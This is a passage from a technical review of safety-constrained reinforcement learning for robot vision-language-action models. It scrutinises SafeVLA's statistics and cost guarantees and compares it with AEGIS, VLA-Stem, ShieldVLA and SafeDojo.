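Success fell by an average of one to five points, depending on how the results are grouped, and by no more than 6.1 points in any single test. Cost was less stable. Repainting the rooms raised it by 67% on ObjNav and 71% on Fetch, and made it almost five times as high on PickUp. All four changes pushed the ObjNav cost above the limit. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the costs "highly stable" and cite PickUp under all changes combined as a case where cost decreased, but in their table it rises slightly, from 0.372 to 0.406.

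New materials on the objects did little harm on Fetch, but new wall and floor colors did a lot. The robot may judge where it can drive partly by colors familiar from training. The table includes no results for FLaRe or SPOC, and the text compares SafeVLA in repainted houses with those policies in ordinary ones. It is therefore uncertain how much of SafeVLA's advantage would remain if all three were tested in repainted houses, though FLaRe's reaction to synonyms suggests that it wouldn't have performed well either.

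DivScene, a dataset of 81 kinds of places including shops, offices and hospitals, is a harder test because the rooms themselves are unfamiliar. SafeVLA succeeded in 39% of episodes there with an average cost of 1.0, compared with 37% and 10.5 for FLaRe, and 28% and 14.4 for SPOC. The relative reduction in cost is slightly larger than in the household tests. SafeVLA succeeded about as often as FLaRe, so it isn't avoiding violations by completing fewer tasks. Both models had their lowest costs (0.4 for SafeVLA and 3.5 for FLaRe) in the group of places labeled safety-critical, one of six groups, which was described as particularly challenging, possibly because the robot had more room to drive there.

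Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the robot had learned to avoid unsafe behavior beyond the five rules it trained on. They asked GPT-4 to propose new categories from records of unsafe behavior, then scored the policies on five of them. These were misuse of electrical appliances, pointless movement such as spinning, getting stuck in doorways, knocking objects down and hitting walls. SafeVLA's total cost under these rules was 0.53. The paper gives FLaRe's total as 11.14, but its five entries add up to 8.15. SafeVLA's cost is well over 90% lower than either figure.

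In the paper's own overlap analysis, the original five predicates already flagged between 95% and 100% of the violations in each new category. Even pointless movement, which need not involve a collision, overlapped by 95%, presumably because a robot that rocks back and forth is usually stuck against something. Zhang and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that their original rules were representative, but it also means that the test mostly counted the same collisions under different names. The smallest improvement was 73%, for knocking objects down, which is probably the category an owner would notice first.

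### Failed tasks and the worst episodes

Zhang and colleagues also claim that SafeVLA's safety is "decoupled" from task success. For FLaRe, episodes with high safety costs tend to fail, and the correlation between cost and success is statistically significant at the 1% level. For SafeVLA, the correlation is −0.18 with a p-value of 0.014. They conclude that there is no correlation because 0.014 is above 0.01.

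At the more common 5% level, the same result would count as significant, which would reverse the paper's conclusion. Missing a significance threshold also doesn't show that a correlation is zero. The numbers support a weak relationship. Failed episodes still tend to have higher safety costs, but whether the robot succeeded explains only about 3% of the variation in cost. For practical purposes, a relationship this weak may be nearly as good as none. An owner mostly wants to know that the robot won't break a lamp when it fails an errand, and the tests with impossible tasks are more direct evidence on that than a p-value.

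A correlation of −0.18 with that p-value also implies a sample of roughly 190 episodes, about the size of one task's test set, not the 543 episodes of all three. The difference matters because Zhang and colleagues base their claim about rare disasters on all test trajectories. They write that SafeVLA eliminated episodes with a cost above 10, and that its worst episode had 1/35 of the cost of FLaRe's worst.

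A maximum cost of 10 per episode is believable for ObjNav, where SafeVLA's average is below 2, but hard to believe for Fetch, where the average is at least 8.08. More than half of the Fetch episodes would need costs between 6 and 10, which would be strange when some runs go smoothly and others get stuck. In repainted houses the average Fetch cost is 15.34, so at least one episode must have exceeded 15. SafeVLA probably does reduce extreme episodes on ObjNav, the easier task, but this doesn't limit how much damage a single run can do.

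### The physical robot

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. The paper's one hardware test used a single PickUp task and a two-armed robot quite different from the simulated Stretch. The robot also used estimates of the objects' positions instead of raw camera images. Zhang and colleagues report neither a success rate nor a violation rate for this test, so it is best read as showing that a policy trained this way can run on a real machine.

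In the simulated houses, the robot had to recognize hazards from images, and tests in repainted rooms showed that this ability is sensitive to appearance. Giving the robot object positions from a separate system removes this step, which is the hardest part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that transfer to physical robots is feasible, partly because SPOC had succeeded in 56% of its trials on one, but those trials measured task success and not damage. They name the reliance on simulation as the work's primary limitation and call extensive testing on physical robots a necessary next step.

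## What a limit on average cost guarantees, and the alternatives

Suppose a robot runs 100 errands. It commits no violations on 99 of them, but on the other it gets stuck and commits 200. Its average cost is 2.0, which satisfies SafeVLA's ObjNav limit of 2.32. A robot that commits two violations on every errand has the same average. The multiplier λ responds only to that average, so training gives the same weight to each violation by either robot.

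The average does limit how often bad runs can happen. Because cost can't be negative, the share of runs with a cost of k or more can't exceed the average divided by k (Markov's inequality). At an average of 2.32, at most 23% of runs can reach a cost of 10, and at most 1.2% can reach 200. A robot that runs five errands a day could still have a disaster of that size about every 17 days.

The average is also taken across houses, so a low average can still leave one household with violations on every errand. If the robot always gets stuck in a hallway in one house out of 50, at a cost of 100 per errand, and incurs no cost in the other 49, the average is again 2.0.

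A designer who cares about the worst runs can limit them directly. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs, for example the worst 5%. For a run's cost C and a level α of 0.95, it is

CVaR = min over z of [ z + E[ max(0, C − z) ] / (1 − α) ].

The robot with one disaster has a CVaR of 2.0 / 0.05 = 40, and the robot with two violations on every errand has a CVaR of 2. A CVaR limit of 5 would reject the first and accept the second. The drawback is that the policy learns about safety from far fewer runs. Zhang and colleagues ran 32 simulated robots in parallel, and on average fewer than two would be in the worst 5% at any time. Their constraint limits average cost, so any reduction in extreme runs is a side effect of lowering the average.

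### Counting violations and measuring damage

SafeVLA's cost also doesn't measure how bad a violation is. Zhang and colleagues chose yes-or-no costs as a clear baseline because severity depends on the setting. Broken glassware in a laboratory, for example, is worse than a dropped cup at home. They note that the method also works with real-valued costs. They leave to future work both severity weights and better ways to trace a violation to the action that caused it.

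Weighting the hazards would hardly change the mathematics, but choosing the weights is difficult because someone would have to decide how many scraped walls are as bad as one fallen knife. A separate limit for each hazard would avoid some of these comparisons, but SafeVLA uses a single limit for all of them.

One way to measure severity comes from Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, a benchmark from Notre Dame and the University of Pennsylvania that is separate from SafeVLA despite its name. For each rule they set a threshold and a higher "severe" level, and score a violation by how far it goes from one to the other:

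d = min( 1, (measured value − threshold) / (severe level − threshold) ).

For contact force, the threshold is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400. A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5, and one of 500 scores the maximum of 1. A run receives the score of its worst violation, so one hard impact counts as worse than fifty light scrapes, whereas SafeVLA's cumulative cost ranks the fifty scrapes as worse. The worst-violation score is also incomplete, because it can't distinguish one hard impact from ten.

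Fan and colleagues take their thresholds from outside references such as safety standards and hardware limits, which makes them easier to interpret than SafeVLA's limit, which is a fraction of another robot's cost. However, their 200-newton threshold comes from a standard for contact between robots and people, and they apply it to furniture.

The Peking University group's next benchmark, VLA-Arena (December 2025), still sums the cost over the run into a single number, with no continuous measure of severity. Fan and colleagues describe 170 tasks along four dimensions, one of which is safety, with five sets of tasks. Each task's definition can include its own formal safety constraints, so a designer could forbid touching a knife in one task and allow it in another. This could fix a weakness of SafeVLA's rules, which ignore the instruction.

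### Correcting actions at run time

*VLSA* makes the more basic objection that methods such as SafeVLA treat safety as a soft objective, through penalties in training, instead of a hard constraint on what the robot does. This is partly unfair, because SafeVLA does set a limit and raises the penalty until the average cost meets it. But λ is used only in training, so nothing checks the robot's actions afterward, even if it steers toward a table in a room unlike those it trained in.

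The alternative in *VLSA*, a system named AEGIS, leaves the VLA untouched and adds a layer between its output and the motors:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at a camera image and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn its pixels into points in space.
3. The software fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around those points. A second ellipsoid stands for the gripper.
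4. At every control step, a solver picks the action closest to the VLA's own that doesn't close the gap between the ellipsoids too fast.

If u is the action and h is the gap, the last step is to

minimize ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h.

With a gap of 10 cm, the gripper may approach at up to 1 meter per second. At 1 cm, the maximum is 10 cm per second, and at zero the gripper can't move closer. If the VLA's action already meets the condition, it passes through unchanged. The solver takes about a third of a millisecond.

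The researchers tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, their set of simulated tabletop tasks with added obstacles. The VLA π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs on its own and in 68.9% with AEGIS. Its task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because a toppled obstacle often blocks the object the robot is meant to pick up.

*VLSA* also proves that its hard constraint will keep the gripper from ever hitting the obstacle, provided that the system has identified the right object and that both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. In practice, 31% of runs still had a collision. The causes included misidentified obstacles, errors in locating them and contact by parts of the arm outside the gripper's ellipsoid. The software also discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's center, so a long handle could end up outside the obstacle's ellipsoid.

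Such a layer needs depth measurements and exact camera positions, and SafeVLA's simulated robot has no depth sensor. The layer also tracks only one obstacle at a time. A gap between two ellipsoids can't represent SafeVLA's rule about precarious objects, which makes bumping a rack unsafe because of the mailbox on top.

Corrections can also disrupt the task. Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA-Stem* that repeated small corrections push the robot away from situations its VLA can handle. They keep the VLA frozen and train a small second policy by reinforcement learning. This policy receives the VLA's planned path, the robot's joint positions, and the location and size of nearby obstacles. It can take a detour or wait for a moving obstacle to pass, and it is rewarded for staying near the planned path, regardless of timing.

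In three simulated tasks with fixed or moving obstacles, VLA-Stem finished without a collision in 52.8% of runs, compared with 23.7% for the better of two AEGIS versions. The comparison favored AEGIS, which received exact obstacle positions and separate tuning for each setting. Even so, AEGIS broke a collision or space rule in about 29% of runs, compared with 21% for VLA-Stem. Zou and colleagues did not test SafeVLA. In trials on a physical arm, they located obstacles with printed markers, which a household robot wouldn't have.

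### Learning where safety can still be kept

A robot can be in trouble before it has hit anything. If it is moving fast and a table is a few centimeters away, the recorded cost is still zero, but no action will prevent the crash. *ShieldVLA* trains a critic to recognize such situations. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is positive in a safe state and negative during a violation. The value of a state is

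V(s) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of γᵗ · ℓ(sₜ).

If V is zero or more, the robot can stay safe indefinitely from its current state; otherwise, every way of acting ends in a violation. Control theorists call this approach Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Because the formula takes the lowest margin along the path rather than the sum, a long safe stretch can't make up for one violation.

Each training update then uses only the task reward where the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe. Elsewhere, the update leaves out the reward and only moves the policy toward safer actions. SafeVLA instead combines reward and cost at every step, with weights that depend on λ.

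This approach still relies partly on average cost. Training pushes harder toward safety when the average cost is higher relative to a budget. That budget is 2.32 for navigation and 8.67 for Fetch, about a fifth of FLaRe's cost on each task. The critic is not used after training, and *ShieldVLA* states that its safety claims are empirical, with no formal guarantee for the trained robot.

The comparison with SafeVLA covers five simulated environments, two of them from Safety-CHORES:

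| Environment | SafeVLA success / cost | ShieldVLA success / cost | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL (simple car) | 22% / 2.66 | 32% / 1.30 | 51% |
| TurtleBot-Nav (wheeled robot) | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.90 | 53% |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 59% / 1.82 | 68% / 1.44 | 21% |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 34% / 8.98 | 49% / 5.50 | 39% |
| Franka-Reach (robot arm) | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.50 | 74% |

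The average gain in success is 13 percentage points, which matches the reported figure. The reported 57% reduction in cost doesn't match these numbers, because the five reductions average 47% and the summed costs fall by 55%. The advantage is smaller on SafeVLA's own benchmark, especially in navigation.

On Safety-CHORES, the comparison looks fair to SafeVLA. Both methods started from the same model and had the same amount of training, and SafeVLA's costs were close to those in its own paper. For the other three environments, *ShieldVLA* doesn't explain how SafeVLA's limit was chosen. Only ShieldVLA was trained three times, and its navigation cost had a standard deviation of 0.23, so the gap of 0.38 in that cost is not very reliable.

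The success rates are harder to trust. *ShieldVLA* counts a run as successful only if it has no violations, which could explain why it reports 59% navigation success for SafeVLA, compared with 86.5% in SafeVLA's own paper. But the baseline without safety training succeeded in 45% of navigation runs at an average cost of 13.2, nearly the same as SPOC's 43% and 13.5 under the looser definition. A robot with that many violations should succeed much less often under the stricter definition.

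The source of the safety signal is also weak. A vision-language model rates each camera frame for hazards such as tight corners and fragile objects, and a simple statistical fit turns the ratings into margins. On Safety-CHORES navigation, the ratings separated safe from unsafe frames with a score of 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a plain collision signal instead, ShieldVLA still had higher success and lower cost than SafeVLA on both Safety-CHORES tasks. The improvement there probably comes more from the critic and the way it divides up training than from the ratings.

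*ShieldVLA* also repeats SafeVLA's test in recolored houses. SafeVLA's navigation cost rose from 1.82 to 3.42, similar to the increase reported in *SafeVLA*, while ShieldVLA's fell from 1.44 to 1.17. *ShieldVLA* attributes this drop to the critic becoming more cautious when the images look unfamiliar. That can't be the whole explanation, since the critic doesn't influence the robot's actions after training.

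### Training inside a video model

SafeVLA's robot learns from mistakes that break things, which is harmless in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the Lagrangian method but has the robot practice in a learned video model. Given a camera image and the next eight actions, the model predicts the next eight frames. A classifier judges from these frames whether the task has succeeded, and another network estimates the probability of a collision at each step.

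For each starting scene, the policy proposes 16 action sequences. Training compares their rewards and costs within the group to get a reward advantage and a cost advantage for each sequence, then subtracts the cost advantage times a multiplier from the reward advantage. The multiplier follows the same kind of rule as SafeVLA's λ. The cost of a sequence is the average of its 16 most dangerous steps, so a long safe stretch doesn't dilute a short crash. The limit still applies to the average over sequences, so a policy can meet it despite a rare disaster, as in SafeVLA.

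The researchers reran SafeVLA's method on OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with seven billion parameters and several hundred times the size of SPOC. All policies began from the same checkpoint, and the trained ones received the same number of updates. These are the SafeLIBERO results with obstacles near the target, with the last column averaged from the paper's results for individual tasks:

| Method | Task success | Success without collision | All runs without collision |
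|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
| PPO, reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 61.4% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% |

SafeDojo's safe success rate was 8.25 points higher than SafeVLA's, mainly because it was better at the tasks. The two avoided collisions about equally often. In layouts that neither had trained on, with obstacles farther away, their safe success rates were nearly the same, at 49.6% and 49.5%.

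AEGIS had the fewest collisions but by far the lowest success rate. In *VLSA*, the same layer had improved the success rate. The two papers used different VLAs, and the layer may disrupt some VLAs but not others.

Some details of the comparison favored SafeDojo. It trained a separate policy for each task, while SafeVLA apparently trained one for each group of four. The researchers also tried several starting values for SafeDojo's multiplier on one of the test tasks and kept the best. Safe success ranged from 26% to 58% across those values. On the other hand, SafeVLA trained in the real simulator and had 4,282 unsafe runs while learning one group of tasks. SafeDojo's video model and collision estimator learned from 750 recorded unsafe runs per group, and training its policy added no more.

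### Larger models and physical robots

VLAs can complete most tasks and still act unsafely. Fan and colleagues tested 24 VLAs, and 15 succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop runs. Each of those 15 still broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of runs. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs were unsafe, depending on the model. GR00T-N1.7, a newer model than OpenVLA-7B, succeeded far more often but was safe in only 72.0% of runs, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B.

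SafeVLA's training seems to help at this scale. In the table above, it raised the share of collision-free runs by about ten percentage points over reward-only training, without reducing task success. In *ShieldVLA*'s Franka-Reach environment, which also uses OpenVLA-OFT, SafeVLA's cost was 70% lower than that of the model without safety training. Both improvements are much smaller than a household would want, since the robot in SafeLIBERO still hit something in more than a quarter of its runs.

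The best physical evidence comes from the *SafeDojo* trials with Franka arms, which covered five tasks with ten attempts each and a box in the way. The policy trained with reward alone completed 18 of 50 attempts, only seven of them without touching the box. SafeVLA completed 20, including 18 without contact, and SafeDojo completed 38, including 35 without contact. With so few attempts the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between seven and 18 contact-free successes is unlikely to be due to chance.

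A large VLA can also be trained for safety without a cost limit. Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to fine-tune π0.5 by direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor the better of two examples. Its share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on one set of tabletop tasks. Most tests of SafeVLA's method on larger models used robot arms at a table. The exception is TurtleBot-Nav in *ShieldVLA*, where OmniVLA, a pretrained navigation model, steers a wheeled robot past a single obstacle in a small walled arena. With SafeVLA's method, the cost there was 34% lower than without safety training. None of these tests took place in a furnished house with several rooms, where SafeVLA made most of its gains.
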